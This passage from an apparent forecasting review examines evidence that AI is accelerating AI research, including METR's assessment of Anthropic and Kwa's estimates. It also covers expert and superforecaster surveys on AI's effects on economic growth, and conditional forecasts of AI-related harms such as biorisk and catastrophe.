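Forecasters also estimated when at least three companies with no more than five full-time employees would each report a value of $10 billion. The median expert gave this a 50% chance by the end of 2032, the public by 2031 and the superforecasters by 2033. All three groups gave it a 5% chance by the end of 2027. Such a company would be worth at least $2 billion per employee, about 140 times the starting figure for top AI companies, which would be hard to explain without a great deal of automation. But the automated work might be marketing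 or customer service rather than research, and a tiny company could also hire contractors. A company with thousands of employees could automate its research and still not count because of its size.

Data centres are an input to the feedback loop. More computing power lets companies run more AI researchers and more experiments, but it also speeds up progress when people do all the research. The experts forecast 92 gigawatts of data-centre power for 2030, which is 2.6 times the 2024 figure and within the International Energy Agency's projected range of 62 to 108. The superforecasters' forecast of 86 gigawatts was not significantly different. Someone who expected a software-driven acceleration could easily give the same forecast as someone who expected none, because power plants and buildings take years to finish.

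Of these indicators, the programming test comes closest to measuring AI research automation. But even a perfect score would show only that AI can solve short, self-contained problems whose answers a computer can check.

### Why research speeds up less than coding

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 50 spent on coding and 50 on everything else, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the project takes 5 + 50 = 55 days, so it is finished only about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project would still take 50 days, so speeding up coding alone could at most double the project's speed.

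The share of the work that AI speeds up therefore matters more than the size of the speedup. If AI made 90 of the 100 days of work ten times as fast, the project would take 19 days, or 5.3 times as fast overall.

This example assumes that every project needs a fixed amount of code, but researchers can change how they work. For instance, they might run ten quick experiments where they would once have thought hard about one. If code and other work had to stay in fixed proportions, Anthropic's researchers could at most have doubled their code output. But Anthropic reported that its contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024.

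In a note for METR that July, Kwa (2026) estimated what this increase meant for research, using a standard economic formula in which one kind of work can partly replace another:

research output = (code)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5

With eight times the code and no change in other work, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Kwa finds that this factor stays between 2.75 and 2.91 across a wide range of assumptions about how easily code can replace other work.

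The estimate is more sensitive to doubts about the code. In a METR experiment in early 2025, programmers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, although that figure is very uncertain. If the same is true at Anthropic, the real increase in code is about 4.4-fold, and Kwa's estimate for researchers falls to about 2. Researchers may also be producing code they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. METR (2026) similarly argues that the speedups people report in a survey of AI use are probably larger than the gain in the value of what they produce. In the 2025 experiment, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

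Faster researchers also have to wait for experiments, which need computing power. Kwa uses an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that, if computing power stays the same, the pace of research is proportional to researchers' speed raised to the power 0.55. By this estimate, a 2.8-fold gain in researchers' speed makes research as a whole about 1.8 times as fast. To double the pace of research, researchers would have to work about 3.5 times as fast.

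So an eightfold increase in code might speed up research by a factor of 1.8. Kwa's own central guess for researchers, 2.5 instead of 2.8, would lower this to about 1.7. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions, and the estimate leaves out any help AI gives with work other than coding.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR then had the equivalent of two and a half people working at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from August to October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the main results.

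METR relied on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times.

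Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth and make the doubling partly an illusion. Alternatively, Anthropic's models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models, which would not cast doubt on the doubling.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at the release of Mythos and otherwise unchanged growth. That explanation no longer works once unreleased internal models are included. LEAP's forecasters could not have seen those models or known how quickly they were improving.

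METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, but thought other factors had played a larger part in late 2025. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if the 80% guess is right, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is close to the figure implied by Kwa's July estimate.

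The agreement may be partly accidental, because the two figures might not measure the same thing. Models improve through both better algorithms and larger training runs. Suppose algorithms normally account for 60% of progress and larger training runs for 40%. If research on algorithms becomes 1.8 times as fast, overall progress becomes only about 1.5 times as fast (0.4 + 0.6 × 1.8).

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result to estimate how much faster researchers would have to work. For overall progress to double, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast. If researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter equally, researchers must then work four to nine times as fast. They also use up the easier ideas sooner, so sustaining the new pace requires a larger speedup, perhaps tenfold by now. Anthropic's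 staff informally report a speedup of about twelvefold, but such self-reports have been wrong before.

The evidence for the 80% is mostly hidden. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster, and that much of the redacted material could be read in several ways. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding too. Outsiders can examine the growth in scores, but they have to trust METR's judgement about its cause.

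Several people who follow the subject closely had expected less. Greenblatt had forecast that AI would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Before the assessment, the most bullish member of the AI Futures Project gave a 50% chance that AI able to replace a company's best researchers would exist before 2029. Afterwards, all of the group's forecasters expected it in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down.

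### Would this meet the pilot's definition?

METR's result does not yet meet the pilot's definition, which requires two years of progress at three times the earlier pace. METR found about one year at twice the earlier pace. However, the two studies start from different baselines, which brings the result much closer to the threshold than it looks.

The pilot compares progress with 2018–2024, while METR compares it with a period that began in March 2024. Epoch AI found that progress on its index sped up by about 90% in April 2024. If the pace before that date was the same back to 2018, and equal gains on the index mean equal proportional gains in effective compute, the pilot's question requires six years' worth of progress at the earlier pace in two years.

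| Period | Using METR's figure for Anthropic | Using its figure for all developers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024–October 2025 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| October 2025–October 2026 | 1.9 × 1.9 = 3.6 | 1.9 × 1.4 = 2.7 |
| Total for the two years | 5.5 | 4.6 |
| Total for October 2025–October 2027, if the latest pace continues | 7.2 | 5.3 |

Neither total had reached 6 by October 2026. At the latest pace, Anthropic's would reach it within another year, but the figure for all developers would not. Reaching 6 by then requires a speed-up of about 1.6 since October 2025, which is inside METR's confidence interval. These calculations are rough, and the pilot's question would instead be settled by a hypothetical panel comparing the economic value of models. The panel might see a smaller acceleration if Anthropic's models have improved less at open-ended work than at well-specified tasks.

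METR's informal description of the pilot question requires faster progress than the formal wording. It describes fitting the three years of progress from before ChatGPT to GPT-5 into each year. Part of that period came after the 2024 speed-up, so the same rough method gives a required pace of about 4.2 a year instead of 3. Anthropic's 3.6 would be too slow even if it lasted. Participants who had the informal version in mind were therefore forecasting a less likely event.

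A "yes" would not prove that the feedback loop caused the acceleration either, because the formal question counts acceleration from any cause. Epoch AI links the 2024 speed-up to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to more reinforcement learning. That speed-up accounts for a large part of the totals in the table.

Anthropic's own policy has a threshold that is easier to reach but takes the cause into account. Cotra explains that the threshold applies when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and automated research is a plausible reason. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had crossed their early-warning threshold,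 but agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

The superforecasters' 8% now looks too low, and the experts' 20% probably does too. A year of progress at Anthropic's current pace might be enough for a "yes" under the question's formal wording. LEAP's fourth survey is harder to judge against METR's findings, because none of the indicators reported here measures the speed of AI research.

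## Forecasts of economic growth under slow and rapid AI progress

Faster AI research does not necessarily speed up economic growth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a 2026 Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper by Karger and colleagues, collects forecasts of how slow, moderate and rapid AI progress would affect the United States. Even with rapid progress, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5% a year in the late 2040s. The last decade in which US growth averaged more than that was 1992 to 2001.

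### Who answered, and what they assumed

The researchers invited 4,866 experts, and about 3% of them completed the survey. The final sample had 69 economists and 52 "AI experts" (27 from industry and 25 policy researchers), as well as 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

Only two of the 69 economists came from the institute's list of well-known economists, such as Nobel laureates, although its summary calls the group "leading". The participants were younger and more often European than the economists invited. Weighting the answers to correct for this lowered the economists' median forecast for growth in the late 2040s under rapid progress from 4% to 3.5%, so the exact figure is unreliable. Experts earned $100 an hour for a survey that took about eight hours, and the prizes were for good explanations rather than accurate forecasts.

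Respondents considered the same three scenarios that LEAP uses, but the question was better because it avoided the confusion between probabilities and vote shares in LEAP's first survey. It asked for the probability that each scenario would be the most common choice of an expert panel at the end of 2030. Respondents saw LEAP's early results before answering, which may have made their forecasts more similar to one another.

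| Average probability | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI experts | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| Public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

### Growth, productivity, work and wealth

Respondents forecast average yearly growth over two five-year periods, first giving an overall forecast and then one for each scenario. The last column below gives the range that the typical respondent thought had an 80% chance of containing the actual growth rate.

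| Median growth forecast | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid | 80% range for 2045–49, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0%–7.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3%–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0%–7.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5%–7.1% |

Under slow progress, the median economist expected 2% growth in both periods. The overall forecast of 2.5% is higher than eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with, most of which are close to 2%.

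The forecasts for 2025–29 are of little use for judging how highly capable AI would affect growth. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, a year after that period ends, so the rapid scenario could come true without its most powerful systems affecting growth in those years. The forecasts for the late 2040s are a better test, because companies would have had at least 14 years to use the technology.

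The economists' other forecasts also show noticeable but familiar change. *Total factor productivity* is the part of output that the quantity of labour and capital does not explain, so its growth is a rough measure of technical progress. *Labour-force participation* is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

| Median economist | Recent value | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid | 80% range for 2050, rapid |
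|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly productivity growth | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% | – |
| Labour-force participation | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.3% | 58.3% | 55.0% | 45.5%–61.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% of households | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% | 69.9%–85.2% |

Superforecasters expected a similar fall in participation, to 54.6% by 2050 under rapid progress, but hardly any effect on inequality. They put the richest tenth's share at 75% with rapid progress and 74.5% overall.

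Karger and colleagues say the drop in labour force participation is equivalent to about 10 million jobs lost to AI. They subtract the economists' rapid-scenario forecast for 2050 (55%) from the slow-scenario one (59.2%) and multiply the difference by 270 million adults. But the result is a number of people outside the labour force, some of whom might have chosen to stop working because AI had made them richer.

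### From growth rates to doubling times

Growth rates that look similar can lead to very different levels of output over time because growth compounds. At a steady rate *g*, output doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, or roughly 70 divided by the percentage growth rate. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection*, a debate about AI and growth, one participant defines "explosive growth" as at least ten times faster than anything seen before. Economists often use a lower threshold of about 30% a year, which is ten times the recent rate.

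| Yearly growth | Years to double | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 28 | Median economist for the late 2040s, overall |
| 3% | 23 | Median AI expert for the late 2040s, overall |
| 3.5% | 20 | Median economist, rapid progress |
| 4% | 18 | Median superforecaster, rapid progress |
| 5.3% | 13 | Median AI expert, rapid progress |
| 10% | 7 | About a quarter of AI experts gave at least this, rapid progress |
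| 15% | 5 | Threshold in the 2022 tournament's growth question |
| 30% | 2.6 | Explosive growth |

One extra percentage point of growth adds up to a large difference over time. The economists' medians imply that the US economy would be 25% larger in 2050 with rapid progress than in their overall forecast. But all four groups' medians are far closer to ordinary growth than to explosive growth. The median AI expert's forecast of 5.3% would have to be almost six times as high to reach 30%.

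### Would agreeing about AI settle the argument?

In 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham argued that people who disagree about AI's effect on growth mostly disagree about future AI capabilities, not the economics. If so, forecasters who agreed about capabilities would largely agree about growth. Karger and colleagues tested this by measuring the sources of the spread in the forecasts.

They first fitted one probability curve to each person's overall forecast and another to their forecast for the rapid scenario. From these two curves and the person's probability of rapid progress, they derived a forecast for the case where progress is not rapid, which combines the slow and moderate scenarios. They then pooled everyone's curves, much as LEAP does, but split the variance by scenario as well as by forecaster. The four resulting parts are shown here for the economists' growth forecasts.

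| Source of variance | 2025–29 | 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth in a given scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement about growth in a given scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the variance in the growth forecasts comes from individual forecasters' uncertainty. About 98% of the variance that comes from disagreement between forecasters concerns how a given level of AI would affect growth, and the remaining 2% concerns how likely rapid progress is.

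A short calculation shows why the last row is so small. It equals the squared difference in expected growth between the two cases, multiplied by the variance of the economists' probabilities. The published figures imply that the economists expected rapid progress to add about one percentage point to growth in 2025–29, and that their probabilities had a standard deviation of about eight percentage points. That gives

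1² × 0.08² ≈ 0.006

This is 0.3% of the total variance, which is about 2.2. If half of the economists were certain of rapid progress and the other half were certain it would not happen, this figure would rise to 1² × 0.5² = 0.25, still less than the 0.36 from disagreement about growth within a scenario. When people think rapid AI progress would add only one percentage point to growth, their growth forecasts depend little on whether they expect it.

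The same is true of the overall forecast. Weighting the economists' medians for 2025–29 by their average probabilities gives

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5%

Raising the chance of rapid progress from 14% to 50%, and shrinking the other two in proportion, would lift this only to about 2.8%.

One limitation of the decomposition is that it treats slow and moderate progress as one case, so disagreement about which of the two will happen counts as disagreement about economics. This error is probably small, because the economists' medians for the two scenarios differ by only 0.6 points. Even if they assigned the scenarios widely different probabilities, that would account for only 1% or 2% of the variance.

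A more serious problem is that the researchers capped growth at 10% a year when pooling the forecasts, to stop a few extreme answers from dominating. Some experts forecast much more than that. If someone expects 30% growth after rapid progress and 2% otherwise, their overall growth forecast depends heavily on how likely they think rapid progress is, but the cap reduces the difference between the two scenarios from 28 percentage points to 8.

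The scenarios also stop in 2030. One economist in the study expected AI to reach the rapid scenario's level by 2050 whichever scenario held in 2030, while another expected it to level off. Their forecasts for the late 2040s could differ because they expect different AI capabilities by then, but under the study's method this would count as disagreement about economics. The study therefore makes a good case against Cunningham's claim as applied to economists' forecasts for the next few years, but a much weaker case for 2050.

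### People who think rapid progress is likely

Karger and colleagues compared the growth forecasts of respondents above and below the sample's median probability of rapid progress. If beliefs about AI drove beliefs about growth, the upper group should forecast more growth. The sizes of the two groups imply that the median was between 10% and 15%, so many people in the upper group still thought rapid progress unlikely.

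| Median growth forecast for 2045–49 | Lower half, overall | Upper half, overall | Lower half, rapid | Upper half, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 3.6% | 5.4% | 5.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 3.7% |

Economists in the upper half expected somewhat more growth than those in the lower half. AI experts and superforecasters in the upper half expected slightly less growth than their counterparts in the lower half if progress was rapid. The groups are small and their forecasts overlap widely, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

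LEAP also asked its own panel a shorter version of the same questions between 9 February and 2 March 2026. The respondents were 54 economists, 126 people from AI industry and policy, 51 computer scientists, 54 or 55 superforecasters and 706 members of the public.

| | Median chance of rapid progress: growth study | Same: LEAP | Growth in 2045–49 if rapid: growth study | Same: LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
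| Economists | 10% | 20% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| AI industry and policy | 15% | 23% | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| Computer scientists | – | 15% | – | 5.5% |
| Superforecasters | 10% | 15% | 4.0% | 3.4% |
| Public | 19% | 20% | 4.5% | 5.0% |

LEAP's economists thought rapid progress twice as likely as the economists in the growth study did, but their overall growth forecast for 2025–29 was the same, at 2.5%. LEAP's superforecasters also thought rapid progress more likely than their counterparts in the growth study did, but expected it to add less to growth. The higher probabilities may reflect a different sample or another few months of AI progress.

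The computer scientists, whom the growth study left out, forecast larger economic changes. Under rapid AI progress, their median forecasts were 5% growth as early as 2025–29 and a fall in labour-force participation to 50% by 2050.

A more important division is between people who expect rapid AI progress to transform the economy and those who don't. About a quarter of the growth study's economists forecast growth of at least 5% for 2025–29 in the rapid scenario. Their median forecast for labour-force participation in 2050, also assuming rapid progress, was 46.6%, compared with 58% among the other economists. The gap was wider among superforecasters. The ten who forecast at least 5% growth had a median of 30%, while the other 22 who answered both questions had a median of 59%. Few superforecasters seem to have expected participation near their overall median of about 55%.

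### Why so little growth?

Economists forecast that AI able to outperform people at most mental and physical work would add only about a percentage point to growth. The reason they gave most often was slow adoption. Electrification, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity because companies had to reorganise around them. The economists also expected shortages of energy, chips and data centres, and thought that an ageing population, trade wars and climate change would hold growth back.

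The forecasts of AI use fit the argument about slow adoption. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expected generative AI to assist 62% of US work hours in 2050, while the median superforecaster expected only 33%. A forecaster who expects two-thirds of work hours to involve no generative AI, 20 years after AI could do nearly all work, would naturally expect modest growth.

Even complete adoption of AI might add little to growth if some essential tasks remain hard to automate. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) describes an illustrative calculation in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, but total output rises by only 19%. Spread over 20 years, that adds about 0.9 percentage points to annual growth, close to what the median economist expected from rapid progress.

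A standard formula shows how this can happen. Suppose AI makes a share *s* of inputs practically unlimited and everything else stays fixed. Output is then multiplied by

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where σ, which must be below 1 here, measures how easily one input can replace another.

| Share of inputs automated | Substitution very hard (σ = 0.2) | Substitution easier (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
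| 50% | 1.19 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 1.8 times | 10 times |
| 100% | No limit | No limit |

With σ at 0.2, automating half of the inputs gives the same 19%. But the gain grows quickly as the share that isn't automated shrinks, and at 100% automation this particular limit disappears. The argument about bottlenecks is therefore strong for AI that does only office work, but much weaker for the rapid scenario, in which robots can also do most physical work.

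GDP could also understate the benefits of AI. One economist pointed out that many uses of ChatGPT are free and so add nothing to GDP, and that AI might lower GDP in some fields by making services such as medical diagnosis cheaper. This could explain a gap between growth and well-being, but probably not the absence of explosive growth in the output of factories and laboratories.

The case for much faster growth starts with companies' ability to copy AI workers. Ordinarily, adding machines brings diminishing gains because there are only so many people to operate them. If machines do the work themselves, their output can pay for more machines, which produce still more. They can also do research that makes each machine more productive. *Forecasts of AI Growth Extended* (2025), a collection of growth forecasts, includes a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which full automation within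 20 years raises growth to about 18% a year, enough to double output roughly every four years.

Partial automation could be enough for very fast growth in some models. Epoch AI's *AI and Explosive Growth Redux* describes simulations in which world output grows 12% when AI has automated 40% of tasks, even on the pessimistic assumption that displaced workers cannot move to other tasks. That result is hard to reconcile with the 19% calculation. Much of the difference arises because the simple formula holds other inputs fixed, while investment in a growth model can keep adding to them.

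Economists disagree just as widely. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts Korinek's 18% a year with Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise US productivity by a total of 0.71% over ten years. But the two estimates are based on very different assumptions about AI, so Korinek and Acemoglu would disagree less about the rapid scenario than this contrast suggests.

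Forecasters can take explosive growth seriously without expecting AI to arrive soon. Ege Erdil expects human-level AI to take decades, but he and Tamay Besiroglu give explosive growth roughly even odds by 2100 if developers build AI that can broadly replace human labour.

People who expect explosive growth suspect that the panel never fully imagined the rapid scenario. An economics professor commenting on *Four Ways Econ Makes People Dumber Re Future AI* complains that economists tacitly treat AI as a tool that people will always use. In *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham (2026) admits working on the economics of AI for two years without really asking what would happen if computers could do everything people can. One economist in the growth study compared the rapid scenario's effect to the spread of personal computers and the internet, which is hard to reconcile with machines that outperform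 people at most work.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have relied too heavily on past growth, because the survey page showed a chart of it. Superforecasters were the only group that cited historical trends more often than any other reason in their explanations. The researchers did not test directly for anchoring, which they could have done by hiding the chart from half of the respondents. They did ask experts and superforecasters to review forecasts that looked inconsistent or extreme, including any growth rate above 30%. The revisions and exclusions that followed lowered the superforecasters' median growth forecast for the late 2040s under rapid progress from 4.5% to 4%.

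Public statements can't establish whether economists take the possibility of rapid AI progress seriously. Cato Institute's *AI Must We Act Now* discusses a statement by hundreds of economists, AI researchers and industry figures, including the Nobel laureates Paul Krugman and Joseph Stiglitz, that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years. Someone who gives rapid progress a 14% chance could sign that statement without changing their forecasts.

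The median forecasts are easier to defend than the ranges around them. Slow adoption and a few persistent bottlenecks could well keep growth near 3.5%. But even assuming AI that outperforms people at most work by 2030, the typical economist put only about a 10% chance on growth above 7% in the late 2040s, which takes a lot of confidence in bottlenecks that no economy has yet tested.

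## Forecasts of harm if AI reaches given capabilities

An unconditional forecast of harm from AI combines a belief about how capable AI will become with a belief about how dangerous that would be. Suppose two people both put the risk of some disaster at 2%. One is certain that AI will gain a dangerous ability but thinks the ability would have a 2% chance of causing the disaster. The other thinks AI has a 10% chance of gaining the ability, which would then have a 20% chance of causing the disaster. Asking both how likely the disaster is if AI gains the ability would reveal this difference. The answers can also help companies and governments decide in advance which test results should lead to stronger safeguards.

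### Scoring a forecast whose condition may never be met

According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), a forecast conditional on X is usually cancelled if X never happens, much as prediction markets refund bets on a condition that fails. Honesty still gives the best expected score, because a cancelled forecast carries no penalty, but the incentive to be honest is weaker. Someone who believes the probability is 5% but reports 1% makes their expected Brier score worse by (0.05 − 0.01)² = 0.0016. If the condition has only a 10% chance of being met, the expected penalty falls to 0.00016.

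Nobody can directly score the difference between two conditional forecasts either. Suppose a forecaster gives a catastrophe a 1% chance after slow AI progress and a 5% chance after rapid progress. At most one of those conditions will come true, so we can't compare outcomes under both to check whether rapid progress makes catastrophe five times as likely.

### Conditional and causal forecasts

Even a perfect conditional forecast may not show what the condition would *cause*. Alexander gives the example of asking whether the US economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 elections. A bad economy under a Republican president could help the Democrats win and then last into 2027, so the right answer would be "yes" even if their victory did the economy no harm.

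Worlds with rapid AI progress may also differ from other worlds in ways that affect the risk of harm. For example, light regulation could make both rapid progress and catastrophe more likely, even if the speed of progress had no effect on the danger.

| | Light regulation | Strict regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this kind of regulation | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of rapid progress | 40% | 10% |
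| Chance of catastrophe, whatever the speed | 6% | 1% |

The chance of catastrophe is 6% in worlds with light regulation and 1% in the rest. Four-fifths of the worlds with rapid progress have light regulation, so the chance of catastrophe given rapid progress is 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 1% = 5%. Only two-fifths of the worlds without rapid progress have light regulation, so the chance in those worlds is 0.4 × 6% + 0.6 × 1% = 3%. Both forecasts are correct, but slowing AI down because of them, without changing the regulation, would not lower the chance of catastrophe.

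The solution in this example is to compare rapid and slower progress under the same regulation, which makes the difference disappear. Forecasting experts made the same point to Alexander, describing a causal forecast as basically a combination of conditional ones. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a person but possibly manageable for an AI forecaster. Choosing the factors still takes judgement, because if rapid progress itself led governments to regulate, holding regulation fixed would hide part of the effect of that progress.

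Skill at causal forecasting is also hard to check, because history can't be rerun. The institute is therefore testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on, as many times as they like. About a year before Alexander's article, the institute had found that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones.

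### The 2025 study of biological risk

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. They first gave an overall estimate, then estimates under 13 hypothetical scenarios for AI's abilities. In one scenario, AI had matched the best of several teams of virologists on a written test of troubleshooting by early 2026. *AI and Biological Risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives both groups' medians.

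| Chance of such an epidemic in a year | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 0.38% |
| If AI matches the top virologists on the test | 1.5% | 0.7% |

The experts' risk estimate rose fivefold and the superforecasters' less than twofold. These results don't look similar, although the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, describes them that way. The two groups' starting estimates were almost the same, so in this 2025 study they disagreed mainly about how much AI would add to the risk. In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, superforecasters gave a 0.8% chance of a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen by 2100 and experts gave 3%, as Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

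Events will be slow to show which group is right. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97% if the yearly risk is 0.3% and 86% if it is 1.5%, so ten such years would favour the lower figure by only about 1.13 to 1.

The participants also considered safeguards. If AI enabled half of non-experts to carry out a difficult laboratory procedure, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%. That fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against *jailbreaks* (ways of getting round a model's safety training) and the law required companies that make DNA to order to screen customers and orders. By these medians, the safeguards would remove about 90% of the added risk. The 0.4% and the 1.5% from the virology test, which TIME reported together, come from different scenarios. The forecast is also conditional, so the drop may partly reflect other precautions that countries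 with such laws would probably take.

### What happened when AI passed the test

The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, and the median respondent did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. In April 2025 SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched them. It answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own fields. The institute thinks AI had probably reached a second of the 13 capabilities.

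The experts' 1.5% forecast was conditional on a result that most of them thought was at least five years away. If they had learned that it had come by early 2026, they would have concluded that AI was improving much faster than they thought, and so might have other dangerous abilities by 2028. That is a good reason to raise a forecast for 2028, but it's separate from the effect of passing this one test. Someone who already expected fast progress should raise their forecast by less. The forecast therefore doesn't establish that the yearly risk is now 1.5%, though TIME's headline, "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely", came close to that claim.

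The institute said it planned to ask the same experts again. A later survey of mostly different people suggests that the jump did not happen. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, months after the o3 result was public. The respondents' median forecast for a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage was again 0.3%.

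Superforecasters made up a larger share of this sample, which would lower the median somewhat, but even their conditional forecast in the first study was 0.7%. Perhaps some respondents hadn't heard about o3, or thought the companies' safeguards were working. They may also have decided that a written test was a weaker sign of danger than it had seemed in the abstract. People often predict their reactions to news poorly, as the 2023 study of skeptics and worried experts also found.

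Parry and colleagues also asked about a randomised trial by the nonprofit Active Site, which measured whether AI helped novices in an actual laboratory. Over eight weeks, some of the 153 novices had access to language models and the rest had only the internet.

| Share of novices who completed all three main tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster's prediction | 8% | 16% |
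| Median virologist's prediction | 30% | 40% |
| Actual | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two actual results is small enough to be chance, so the trial found no clear benefit from mid-2025 AI. The superforecasters were the most accurate, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists, but the samples were small and the differences between the groups weren't statistically significant. These forecasters overestimated AI's practical help, while most participants in the earlier study underestimated its test scores. A model can answer a virologist's questions correctly without being able to make a novice competent in the laboratory.

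When 65 of the respondents saw the trial's results three months later, 26 lowered their forecasts of an outbreak, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The respondents also forecast the risk under different results for a repeat of the trial in 2026. If 25% of the novices with AI succeeded, against 5% of those without, the median rose to 0.7%. If half of the novices with AI succeeded, it rose to 1.3%. This group thought a fivefold gain in laboratory success would roughly double the risk, whereas the 2025 experts thought a good score on a written test would multiply it by five. Laboratory success is much closer to the actual danger, so it should raise the forecast more. The 1.5% therefore looks too high as an estimate of what passing the test would add by itself.

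### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

LEAP's ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, used the slow and rapid scenarios for AI by the end of 2030 as broader conditions. Panelists estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe, again defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these medians for the experts.

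| AI-caused catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Rapid divided by slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the risk by 2030 differs about twelvefold. In percentage points, the 2030 difference is much smaller, at 0.9 compared with 4 by 2050 and 8 by 2100. The twelvefold ratio also depends on the 0.08% estimate, which should not carry much weight because people find it hard to tell such small probabilities apart. The scenarios describe AI at the *end* of 2030, so the most capable systems might have little time to cause a catastrophe before the 2030 deadline.

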